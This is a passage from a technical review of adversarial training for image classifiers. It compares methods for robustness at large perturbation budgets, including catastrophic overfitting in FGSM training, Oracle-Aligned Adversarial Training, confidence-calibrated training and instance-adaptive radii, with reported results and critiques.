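By contrast, a ResNet-50 trained from random weights with FGSM ended with almost no robustness at 8/255. A robust starting point probably helps, as it does in Extended Adversarial Training, but the two networks also had different architectures.

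Avoiding collapse is not enough to make a network usefully robust. Training only the final layer prevented collapse even at 32/255, but the layers below were frozen and could not learn new robust features. At that budget, the FGSM network's robust accuracy was half the PGD network's and about 6 points lower, which implies roughly 6% and 12%.

### Collapse as weight drift

These methods change the attack or the loss. Pan looked instead at how the weights move during a collapse, using plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Every 100 batches, Pan saved the current weights w and their moving average w̄, which each training update changes slightly:

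w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

Over the 100 batches of the collapse, the current network's accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The FGSM direction, which had been close to the PGD direction, became unrelated to it. The averaged network's robust accuracy stayed between 44% and 46%.

Pan then measured the loss and robustness at points on the straight line between the two sets of weights:

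w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄), for α from 0 to 1

After the collapse, moving from the average to the current weights destroyed 69% to 77% of the network's robustness, but the training loss, with FGSM perturbations recomputed at every point, stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Gradient descent responds only to changes in the loss, so almost nothing pushes the weights back. Pan attributes the collapse to random noise in the updates, saying it lets the weights drift in directions that barely change the loss until robustness disappears.

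The measurements explain well why training doesn't recover, but they are less convincing on why the collapse begins. The training loss is flat along this line partly because it relies on FGSM, which no longer works by the end of the line, so the flatness may be another symptom of the failing attack. Pan also acknowledges that the drift under plain FGSM training is only partly random and has a consistent direction, which eventually pulls the average along. Random drift therefore does not fully describe the runs in which Pan made the diagnosis.

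The proposed remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. With a threshold of 10 points, one run reset an epoch later, when the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and ended at 7.9% accuracy against AutoAttack instead of 50.6%.

Pan combined the reset with a one-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed when resets were disabled. None of the four collapsed when resets were enabled, and their average accuracy against AutoAttack was 50.5%. But only one of those four runs used a reset. Another stayed robust without one, even though the run with the same random seed had collapsed when resets were disabled. The main comparison therefore contains only one case of a reset preventing a collapse, and Pan notes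 that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In a separate run with the seed from that case, resetting at a fixed epoch worked almost as well, which supports the idea that resets help.

The reset does not make plain FGSM training reliable, because the averaged weights deteriorate there too. Pan made the diagnosis at 8/255 and tested the remedy only at that budget, so it is unknown whether the averaged weights would stay robust at 16/255.

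### Concentrated gradients as a rival explanation

Mehouachi and Jabari attribute the collapse to the shape of the gradient. FGSM moves every colour value by the same amount, which works well if many values matter about equally. If the gradient is concentrated in a few values, most of the perturbation goes to values that hardly affect the loss. They measure this with

PR₁ = ( ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂ )²

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. PR₁ is roughly the number of values that matter. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign is √(PR₁/d), where d is the total number of values. A CIFAR-10 gradient spread evenly over 30 of the 3,072 values has a PR₁ of 30 and a cosine of about 0.1, so the FGSM step is nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

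On CIFAR-10, PR₁ fell sharply as the collapse began. That timing fits the theory, but the drop could also be a result of the collapse. Mehouachi and Jabari also observed that training collapsed under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 but not under an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. This is weak evidence that the choice of norm made the difference, because the full ℓ∞ perturbation is about 14 times as long in ℓ2 distance as the ℓ2 budget allows.

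Their remedy replaces the ℓ∞ norm with an ℓp norm and lowers p when the gradient becomes concentrated, so that the perturbation follows the gradient more closely. On ImageNet at 6/255, this gave 19.8% robust accuracy, compared with 17.1% for N-FGSM and almost zero for plain FGSM. But lowering p at the same ε also makes the perturbation smaller. With p = 32, for example, a perturbation spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by only 78% of ε, so some of the added stability may come from a weaker attack.

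The two accounts could both be right, since a concentrated gradient could make FGSM fail and the flat training loss could then stop the network from recovering. Mehouachi and Jabari's analysis is more useful for large budgets because it includes a measure of how much the best perturbation differs from a one-step estimate, and that measure grows in proportion to ε. Pan's account has no term for the budget, so it does not predict that collapse becomes more common as the budget grows.

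### Checks for a claim of large-budget robustness

Shaeiri and colleagues followed a published checklist that includes black-box, gradient-free and brute-force attacks, and their MNIST defences passed. The failures described above suggest what any claim of robustness at a large budget should survive:

- Accuracy should fall to chance at a test budget where success is impossible. For images with values from 0 to 1, that means testing at 0.5 and including the uniform grey image among the attacks.
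- Accuracy should never rise as the test budget grows. If it does, the attack is failing at the larger budget.
- Further steps, smaller steps and new random starts should eventually stop lowering the accuracy. A three-step attack is no substitute: in one of Pan's runs, accuracy against three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network.
- The network should also withstand attacks that use a different loss or no gradients. One of Pan's collapsed networks kept 25.6% accuracy against 50-step PGD but only 7.6% against AutoAttack. The sweep up to 16/255 by Teymourian and colleagues still needs this test.
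- Results should cover several complete runs and images that played no part in choosing the network. Zhao and Bagchi report the best epoch, which can hide a later collapse. The collapsed network that kept 25.6% on test images had scored 59% against ten-step PGD on the held-out images used to select it.
- People should look at a sample of the successful attacks, since some may have changed the oracle label.

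## Training targets that change with distance from the original image

A network can pass every check for false robustness and still have learned to resist perturbations that change what the image appears to show. Ordinary adversarial training gives a perturbed image the label of the original, however far the attack has moved it. If the attack makes a frog look like a deer, the loss still penalises any answer except "frog". In *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness Beyond Perceptual Limits*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2021) show a CIFAR-10 frog that could pass for either animal at a perturbation budget of 16/255 and looks like a deer at 24/255.

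One response is to replace the fixed label with a training target that depends on how far the image has moved from the original, or on what the perturbed image now resembles. A training target is the set of class probabilities that the loss trains the classifier to output, so the target for a perturbed frog image can assign less than 100% to frog.

### Existing methods at twice the standard budget

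Addepalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four existing methods, first at 8/255 and then at 16/255. In the table, AWP means AWP-TRADES and FAT means friendly adversarial training.

| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | GAMA-PGD at 8/255 | GAMA-PGD at 16/255 | Square at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12% | 49.03% | 15.77% | 26.47% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.66% | 26.73% | 32.25% |
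| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.63% | 19.27% | 27.82% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.64% | 10.10% | 18.87% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47% | 50.06% | 19.66% | 28.51% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.85% | 15.92% | 24.16% |
| FAT | 8/255 | 84.36% | 48.41% | 15.18% | 25.07% |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.27% | 47.68% | 22.93% | 29.47% |

Every method lost clean accuracy at the larger budget, from 5 points for TRADES to 16 for PGD. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss to the conflict over labels, which is plausible because a network trained to label an image "frog" when it looks like a deer will probably also become worse at recognising real deer.

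But the conflict can't explain everything in the table. TRADES and AWP became less robust even at 16/255, the budget used to train them. Robust accuracy counts the original label as correct, so a network that had learned to call the deer-like image a frog would score well.

A further experiment suggests that the details of training affect robustness. Addepalli and colleagues trained another AWP network at a constant 16/255, but generated the attacks by raising the classification loss, as PGD does, instead of the TRADES penalty. They also doubled the image perturbation when computing the weight perturbation. The new network's clean accuracy was 71.64%, almost the same as that of the AWP network in the table, but its robust accuracy against GAMA-PGD at 16/255 was 25.91% instead of 15.92%. The two networks differed by about ten points in robust accuracy even though they had the same conflict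 over labels.

### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

Addepalli and colleagues' method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT), is designed to keep the network's answer the same only where a person's would be. Because people can't check every training image, the method uses different kinds of attack to produce perturbations that probably preserve the label and others that may change it.

The budget rises during training. In epoch t of T it is

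ε(t) = max( ε_max/4, ε_max · t/T )

With a maximum of 16/255 and 110 epochs, the budget is 4/255 for the first 27 epochs, 8/255 at epoch 55 and 12/255 about three-quarters of the way through. Up to that point the method is close to AWP-TRADES. An attack raises the classification loss within the current budget, and the weight update lowers

L(f(x), y) + β · KL( f(x + δ) ‖ f(x) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. The weight β is 1.5 at this stage and rises to 3 by the end of training.

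Above 12/255, the method alternates between two kinds of batch. Half the batches use a mixed target. An ordinary multi-step attack first looks for a perturbation δ_ref within a larger reference budget, 24/255 for the ResNet-18. The method then clips this perturbation to the current budget to get δ, and trains the network's output on x + δ to match

α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ_ref)

The method uses the network's prediction on the strongly perturbed image as a guess at what a person would see there. Suppose the network assigns the clean image probabilities of 0.8 for frog and 0.1 for deer, and the strongly perturbed image 0.3 and 0.6. With α = 0.7, the target is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65 for frog and 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25 for deer. Training still pushes the network to favour frog, but no longer pushes it to ignore the resemblance to a deer.

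In the ResNet-18 experiments, α falls from 1 to 0.8 as the budget rises from 12/255 to 16/255. The paper's main text describes α as increasing, but only a falling α increases the perturbed prediction's share of the target. At 0.8, the target in the example would be 0.70 frog and 0.20 deer, a modest change from ordinary training. For the larger WideResNet-34-10, Addepalli and colleagues set α to 0.45 and the reference budget to 16/255. With the same predictions, the target would then be 0.525 frog and 0.375 deer.

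The other batches use an attack with a perceptual penalty. It maximises

L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · LPIPS(x, x + δ)

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network and adds up the distances between their features in its intermediate layers. The penalty discourages changes that make the image look like something else, so this attack should find perturbations that fool the network but not a person. The target for these batches is the network's prediction on the clean image.

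LPIPS distances depend on the network used to compute them. Addepalli and colleagues found that the usual network, an AlexNet with ordinary training, gave similar distances for perturbations generated from ordinary and robust networks, even though the images from robust networks look far more like other classes. An adversarially trained network clearly separated the two kinds. OA-AT therefore computes LPIPS with a moving average of the network it is training, so it needs no separate model.

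The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over the same period that α falls. Addepalli and colleagues looked for the smallest value of λ at which most attacked images still resembled their originals. At λ = 2, the attack was often too weak to fool the network.

### Results at similar clean accuracy

For a fair comparison, Addepalli and colleagues tuned the existing methods to about 80% clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, which meant training most of them at 8/255 to 11/255. The next table compares OA-AT with AWP, the strongest existing method overall. The smaller and larger test budgets are 8/255 and 16/255, except on SVHN, where they are 4/255 and 12/255. CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 160 × 160 pixel images.

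| Dataset and network | Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, smaller budget | AutoAttack, larger budget | Square and RayS, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AWP | 80.47% | 49.87% | 19.23% | 27.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | OA-AT | 80.24% | 50.88% | 22.05% | 29.56% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 23.11% | 30.87% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | OA-AT | 85.32% | 58.04% | 26.57% | 35.31% |
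| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | AWP | 59.88% | 25.52% | 8.28% | 11.85% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | OA-AT | 60.27% | 26.00% | 9.95% | 13.48% |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | AWP | 91.91% | 75.72% | 30.31% | 35.49% |
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | OA-AT | 94.61% | 77.96% | 33.63% | 39.24% |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | AWP | 82.73% | 57.40% | 28.86% | 42.52% |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | OA-AT | 82.98% | 59.31% | 31.78% | 48.01% |

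OA-AT is more robust in every row, usually by one or two points at the smaller budget and two to five at the larger one. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the standard deviation over three OA-AT runs was below 0.2 points for every measure, so those gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Training OA-AT for 110 epochs took 7 hours 16 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 7 hours 27 minutes for AWP.

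The WideResNet also became more robust in other norms. Its accuracy against AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 1, twice the usual budget, rose from 28.9% to 34.5%. When Addepalli and colleagues used ℓ2 perturbations in training as well, the CIFAR-10 gains were smaller. Accuracy against Square at an ℓ2 budget of 1 rose from 64.2% to 66.5%, and accuracy against AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5 hardly changed.

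Some other entries in the paper's tables look wrong. Extended Adversarial Training combined with PGD is listed at 17.81% accuracy against GAMA-PGD at 16/255 and 19.53% against AutoAttack, while the combination with AWP is listed at 20.04% and 16.67%. For every other CIFAR-10 method, accuracy is slightly lower against AutoAttack than against GAMA-PGD, so the two AutoAttack figures are probably swapped. On Imagenette, OA-AT's listed accuracy of 48.66% against GAMA-PGD at 16/255 doesn't fit its 31.78% against AutoAttack or AWP's 29.14% against GAMA-PGD. None of these entries affects the comparison above.

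### What the new targets contribute

PGD training at 16/255 was more robust than OA-AT at that budget. It reached 26.73% against GAMA-PGD, compared with 22.73% for OA-AT, and was about a point better against Square. But its clean accuracy was only 64.93%, 15 points lower than OA-AT's, and it was almost five points less robust at 8/255. The evidence supports the claim that OA-AT offers a better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, but not that it is the most robust method at large budgets.

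Addepalli and colleagues also removed parts of the method to measure their effects on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18:

| Version | Clean accuracy | GAMA-PGD at 8/255 | GAMA-PGD at 16/255 | Square at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant budget, no penalty, no mixed target | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% | 31.75% |
| Rising budget, no penalty, no mixed target | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% | 32.01% |
| Rising budget and mixed target | 78.47% | 50.60% | 24.05% | 31.37% |
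| Rising budget and perceptual penalty | 79.29% | 50.60% | 23.65% | 31.23% |
| Full method | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |

The rising budget contributes most of the improvement in clean accuracy, 5.5 points, and adds 2.9 points of robustness at 8/255, but it slightly lowers accuracy against GAMA-PGD at 16/255. The version in the second row is nine points more robust at 16/255 than the ordinary AWP network trained at a constant 16/255, which had 15.92%. This gap probably comes from the changes to the attack and the weight perturbation rather than from the rising budget, because the constant-budget version in the first row was even more robust.

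Together, the mixed target and the perceptual penalty add 3.1 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points of robustness at 8/255. At 16/255, they lower accuracy by 2.2 points against GAMA-PGD and 0.9 points against Square. Some drop against GAMA-PGD is intended, because a network that correctly changes its answer when a perturbation changes the label counts as fooled. If that were the only effect, accuracy against Square should have stayed the same, since Addepalli and colleagues chose Square for perturbations that preserve the label. The small drop suggests that the new components also slightly reduce the robustness they are meant to keep.

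On the WideResNet, by contrast, adding the perceptual penalty raised clean accuracy from 83.5% to 85.3% and slightly raised accuracy against the Square attack.

LPIPS may not be essential. Addepalli and colleagues replaced it with a discriminator, a second network trained to tell whether a perturbation belongs to the image it is paired with or to another image in the batch. A perturbation that turns a frog into a deer follows the shapes in the picture, so penalising perturbations that match their image should also discourage changes of label. This version had 80.56% clean accuracy and 31.17% accuracy against Square, almost the same as the full method.

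### The network as a stand-in for people

The quality of the mixed target depends on how well the network predicts what a person would see. If the network switches to "deer" while a person still sees a frog, the target gives the correct label less weight and may make the network easier to fool. If the network still predicts "frog" after a person has started to see a deer, the target doesn't correct the error.

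The guess should be useful late in training. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from robust networks can steer people toward a chosen category, while perturbations of the same size from ordinary networks hardly affect them. OA-AT doesn't use the guess until the last quarter of training, when the network is already fairly robust. The larger reference budget should also help, because it is easier to tell where an attack is heading once it has moved further toward "deer". But if the reference budget is too large, clipping removes more of the perturbation, which weakens training. Addepalli and colleagues tested reference budgets from 16/255 to 32/255 and chose 24/255.

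Their theoretical support is weaker. They use the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. They treat the strong feature as what people see and the weak ones as irrelevant to people. An attack on an ordinary classifier changes the weak features, while an attack on a robust classifier has to change the strong one. But the budget in their analysis is only twice the mean of a weak feature. With a mean of 0.03, the attack moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, which wouldn't change a person's answer or the classifier's. The model shows which direction an attack would take, but changing the label would require a much larger budget.

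They also prove that the attack with the perceptual penalty preserves labels for some value of λ. The proof lets λ grow until the penalty outweighs everything else and the attack hardly changes the image. It doesn't guarantee that the attack preserves labels at λ = 1, the value they use, or that the attack is strong at that value.

Addepalli and colleagues did not compare OA-AT's predictions with people's labels on altered images. They list sensitivity to real changes of label among the ideal goals of a defence, but do not measure it because such labels are expensive to collect. When they tested LPIPS, they classed perturbations as label-changing or label-preserving according to the network that produced them, and judged the results from example images. The test by Tramèr and colleagues, which compares predictions with human labels, would show whether OA-AT is sensitive to real changes of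 label. Without such a test, the higher clean accuracy is only indirect evidence that the network agrees more often with people.

They also treat perturbations of up to 12/255 as imperceptible during training, but elsewhere put that limit at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Human labels from the study by Bartoldson and colleagues cast doubt even on the lower limit. Training therefore probably assigns the original label to some images that people would label differently after the perturbation, because those images are closer to the original than the distance at which the mixed targets begin.

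### Measuring with attacks that use no gradients

At 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues rely mainly on the Square and RayS attacks, because gradient attacks on a robust network tend to change the image's true label. Square and RayS need 5,000 and 10,000 queries per image, which is far too slow for training, so the attack with the LPIPS penalty serves as a faster substitute.

Square and RayS are fairly weak attacks, so accuracy against them is probably too high. Accuracy against AutoAttack may be too low, because it counts correct changes of answer as errors. If Square and RayS always preserve the label and AutoAttack finds nearly every possible error, the true accuracy against label-preserving perturbations at 16/255 lies between the two. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, that range is 22.1% to 29.6% for OA-AT and 19.2% to 27.2% for AWP.

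These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that OA-AT is better at what it aims to do. But OA-AT leads on both measures, so it would be odd if it lost on the one between them. Addepalli and colleagues also attacked both networks at 16/255 with a series of penalised attacks, gradually raising the penalty so that the perturbations went from label-changing to label-preserving. OA-AT had higher accuracy throughout, whether the penalty used LPIPS or the discriminator. Its lead over AWP is also larger on high-contrast images, whose labels are harder to change.

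Relying on gradient-free attacks would be risky if the network's gradients were also misleading. At the standard budget of 8/255, Addepalli and colleagues ran nine attacks on the ResNet-18, including 50-step PGD with 1,000 random restarts, and none reduced its accuracy below the 50.88% measured under AutoAttack. Accuracy against seven-step PGD also fell to zero as the budget grew, and the loss under FGSM rose almost linearly up to 16/255. These results make serious gradient masking unlikely, although the nine attacks were run only at 8/255.

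### Confidence that falls with distance

OA-AT has to guess which class a perturbed image resembles. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, avoid the guess by teaching the network to become less certain as the perturbation grows, and then letting it refuse to answer. With K classes, the target for a perturbed image is

λ · (original label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class), where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

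Here λ depends on distance and is separate from the weight on the LPIPS penalty. It is 1 for the clean image and 0 at the edge of the budget. Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, which makes λ fall quickly. A tenth of the way to the edge, λ is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so with ten classes the target for an image of a frog assigns 41% to the frog class. Halfway to the edge, it assigns that class barely more than the 10% that every class gets at the edge.

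Half of each batch is clean images with their usual labels, and the other half is perturbed images. The training attack searches for the perturbation that gives some wrong class the highest confidence. After training, Stutz and colleagues choose a confidence threshold that at least 99% of correctly classified clean images pass. The classifier rejects any input whose confidence is below that threshold.

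Changing the target with distance helps when the perturbation budget is large enough to reach another class. Suppose 70% of the data consists of copies of one frog picture and 30% of copies of one deer picture, and the two pictures are ε apart. Ordinary adversarial training turns frogs into the deer picture and labels them "frog". The deer picture then appears with the label "frog" more often than "deer", so the classifier does best by labeling even real deer "frog", and clean error is 30%. With confidence-calibrated targets, the attacked frogs have a target of half frog, half deer. The average target for the deer picture is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% deer, and the classifier labels both clean pictures correctly.

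Stutz and colleagues describe this as preserving both accuracy and robustness. But an attacker can still turn the frog picture into the deer picture, and the classifier will then classify it as a deer. The ordinary definition of robust accuracy counts this as an error, though a classifier can avoid it only by misclassifying real deer. The classification is correct by the oracle label, because the image now shows a deer.

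The networks were trained at one perturbation budget and tested at a larger one. The table compares the method with PGD training on the same mixture of clean and perturbed images. Robust error here covers only images with at least one perturbed version that passes the threshold. It is the fraction of these images for which a version that passes is misclassified.

| Dataset | Method | Clean error without rejection | Robust error at the training budget | Robust error at the larger budget |
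|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.3, then 0.4) | PGD training | 0.5% | 1.7% | 100.0% |
| MNIST (0.3, then 0.4) | Confidence-calibrated | 0.3% | 7.4% | 11.9% |
| SVHN (0.03, then 0.06) | PGD training | 3.4% | 56.0% | 88.4% |
| SVHN (0.03, then 0.06) | Confidence-calibrated | 2.9% | 39.1% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (0.03, then 0.06) | PGD training | 16.6% | 62.7% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (0.03, then 0.06) | Confidence-calibrated | 10.1% | 68.4% | 92.4% |

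The budgets of 0.03 and 0.06 are close to 8/255 and 15/255. On MNIST and SVHN, but not on CIFAR-10, low confidence carried over well to perturbations larger than any in training. A larger TRADES network had a robust error of 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at 0.06. The method did better on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 perturbations, with a robust error of 52.2% at a budget of 2, compared with 98.4% for PGD training. Its clean error was only slightly higher than that of ordinary training, at 10.1% compared with 8.3%.

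Stutz and colleagues used seven kinds of attack with up to 50 restarts and kept the worst result for each image. On SVHN at 0.03, combining the attacks raised the confidence-calibrated network's error from 23.6% under the best single attack to 39.1%. The PGD-trained network's error rose less, from 52.1% to 56.0%. The large increase for the confidence-calibrated network suggests that adding more attacks could raise its error further.

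The robust errors above aren't comparable with OA-AT's robust accuracies, because a rejected image doesn't count as an error, and OA-AT must always name a class. A classifier that rejected every attacked image would have no robust error, even if a person could recognise all of them. Rejection is a good result for an image halfway between a frog and a deer, but a poor one for a visibly noisy image of a frog.

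Allowing a classifier to reject images raises the limit on the perturbations it could resist in principle. Without this option, two images of different classes conflict once an attacker can move both to their midpoint. A classifier that can reject the midpoint makes an unavoidable error only when an attacker can turn one image into the other. For the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes, this doubles the budget at which they conflict, from 27/255 to 54/255. The CIFAR-10 results use a budget of 0.06, or about 15/255, which is far below this limit.

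### Wrong labels just beyond the budget

Helper-based adversarial training keeps the original label within the perturbation budget and changes it beyond that. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, argue that adversarial training moves the decision boundary further than necessary in the directions an attacker would take, which shrinks the regions of neighbouring classes and lowers clean accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that this problem affects more images as ε grows, with some perturbed images landing among the clean images of other classes.

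The remedy is to add training images, called helpers, with deliberately wrong labels. If an attack moves a frog image toward "deer", a helper further along the same path is labelled "deer", so the decision boundary has to fall between the attacked image and the helper. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* describes the method as TRADES with an extra regularisation term. Unlike OA-AT's mixed target, this term leaves the "frog" label on the attacked image, so the label still conflicts with the image if it already looks like a deer.

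Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report notably higher clean accuracy with no loss of robustness, and a better trade-off between the two than existing defences. However, the label on a helper image is only a guess. If the image still looks like a frog to a person, the network learns to misclassify a perturbation just outside the budget, so the method could be a poor way to gain robustness beyond the training budget.

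Later work has continued to look for alternatives to the fixed label. *Robust Alignment* (2026), which cites both the confidence-calibrated and the helper-based methods, and *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) both address the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* questions whether a clean image and its perturbed copy should share a class, and introduces dummy classes to separate the goals of clean accuracy and robustness. An extra class for perturbed frogs might make training easier, but at a large perturbation budget the method would still need a way to decide when a perturbed frog has become a deer.

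## Fitting the allowed perturbation to each image

A simpler option than using mixed targets or lowering the target confidence for heavily perturbed images is to keep the original label and perturb the image less. Images differ in contrast and in other ways, so a single budget of 16/255 may be too small for a dark bird against a bright sky and too large for a brown bird in brown grass.

In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) argue that this problem already exists at the standard budget. They show a CIFAR-10 bird that an attack can make look like a deer within 8/255. A network that still labels the altered image "bird" will also misclassify any real deer that looks the same. Yang and colleagues found no conflicts between CIFAR-10 training images at budgets below about 27/255, but that doesn't refute the argument, because the deer need not be in the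 dataset. The human labels from Bartoldson and colleagues support a milder version of the claim, that a minority of images lose their label at 8/255.

*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the damage from too large a perturbation budget with two classes of points that a straight line separates with a margin of 1.75 on each side. Adversarial training with a budget of 1 finds nearly the best line. With a budget of 4, no line can classify every point correctly under all allowed perturbations, and training produces a much worse line that misclassifies clean points.

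### A radius that follows the network's successes

Instance-adaptive adversarial training, the method from Balaji and colleagues, gives each training image its own budget, or radius, εᵢ. In each epoch it attacks the image with a slightly larger budget than the current one and, if the network fails, with the current budget too. The results determine a candidate radius:

- εᵢ + γ if the network resists the larger attack
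- εᵢ if it resists only the attack at the current radius
- εᵢ − γ if it resists neither

The new radius is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the candidate. On CIFAR-10, γ is 1.9 on the 0–255 scale, so a radius changes by at most 0.19 per epoch.

Consider one image in the ResNet-18 run. Every image has a radius of 8 for the first five epochs, because an untrained network fails against nearly every attack and the radii would otherwise shrink rapidly. In epoch 6, the network resists an attack of size 9.9, and the radius becomes 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 9.9 = 8.19. In epoch 7, it fails against an attack of size 10.09 but resists one of size 8.19, so the radius stays the same. In epoch 8, it fails at both sizes, so the candidate radius is 6.29 and the radius returns to 8.00. If the network resisted every attack on an image, the radius would reach 17.5 after 50 epochs, and if it never resisted one, the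 radius would reach zero after about 42.

The weight update uses the perturbed image if the network classifies the clean one correctly, and the clean image otherwise.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the method raised the ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 83.2% to 87.3% but lowered its robust accuracy against 1,000-step PGD from 42.4% to 41.2%. For a WideResNet, it raised clean accuracy from 86.9% to 91.3% (90.7% in two other tables) and robust accuracy from 44.8% to 46.5%. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 gained almost nine points of clean accuracy and lost about three points of robust accuracy.

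The average radius on CIFAR-10 settled near 11/255, so a smaller average radius doesn't explain the gains. Balaji and colleagues also trained networks at every fixed radius from 1/255 to 8/255, and the adaptive networks had a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of them.

Their largest test budget was 16/255, on ImageNet, four times the standard one. The baselines for that test were networks trained with a fixed budget of 16/255.

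| Network | Training budget | Clean accuracy | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Fixed | 51.0% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 35.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Adaptive | 62.7% | 61.5% | 54.6% | 39.9% | 22.7% |
| ResNet-152 | Fixed | 57.3% | 56.8% | 54.8% | 49.9% | 40.4% |
| ResNet-152 | Adaptive | 67.4% | 66.0% | 59.3% | 45.0% | 27.9% |

Adaptive radii help at small budgets and hurt at large ones. The attack in these tests had to make the network predict one randomly chosen wrong class, which is much harder than causing any error, so all the robust accuracies are high. The ResNet-50 trained with a fixed radius loses only 0.1 points at 4/255. Balaji and colleagues report no ImageNet network trained with a smaller fixed radius, such as 8/255, so it is unclear how much of the clean accuracy comes from fitting the radius to each image and how much from using smaller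 perturbations.

### Training at the decision boundary

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, adjust the budget by measuring each image's margin, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction to a wrong one:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y

Max-margin adversarial training tries to increase the margin of every correctly classified image up to a limit, d_max. It minimises

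Σ max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β · (ordinary loss on misclassified images)

The sum covers the correctly classified images. Once an image's margin reaches d_max, it contributes nothing more to the sum.

The method increases an image's margin by finding the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification and lowering the loss at that point. The perturbed image is on the decision boundary, so lowering its loss puts it on the correct side and moves the boundary away from the original image. Training at a fixed budget doesn't guarantee this. If an image's margin is 5/255 and the budget is 8/255, an update can lower the loss at 8/255 while the boundary at 5/255 stays in place or moves closer to the image.

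Finding the smallest perturbation exactly is intractable, so Ding and colleagues approximate it. They run PGD with the image's margin from the previous epoch as the budget, then do a ten-step bisection search along the direction PGD found. If PGD fools the network with a budget of 6/255, they search for the boundary between 0 and 6/255. Otherwise, they search beyond 6/255.

In practice, a third of the training loss comes from clean images. Without this term, the loss surface became so flat that good perturbations were hard to find with PGD. One network trained without it had 53.7% robust accuracy at 8/255 against direct attacks, but only 46.3% when Ding and colleagues added perturbations made for other networks. Including the clean-image term reduced the gap from seven points to three.

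The next table gives CIFAR-10 results under both kinds of attack together. Every network is a WideResNet-28-4 except the TRADES one, a larger network that Zhang and colleagues released.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, fixed 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| PGD, fixed 16/255 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
| PGD, rising to 24/255 | 58.4% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% | 3.1% |
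| Max-margin, d_max = 12/255 | 88.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Max-margin, d_max = 32/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

With d_max at 32/255, max-margin training has nearly the same clean accuracy as PGD training at 8/255 and is 6.6 points more robust to attacks of size 16/255. It is also much less sensitive to the perturbation size chosen for training. Its clean accuracy changes by only four points between the two values of d_max, while PGD training loses 16 points when the training perturbation goes from 8/255 to 16/255 and does no better than chance at a fixed 24/255. But TRADES is about as robust to attacks of size 16/255 and considerably more robust at 8/255, though its larger network may account for some of that. No network in the table is usefully robust at 32/255.

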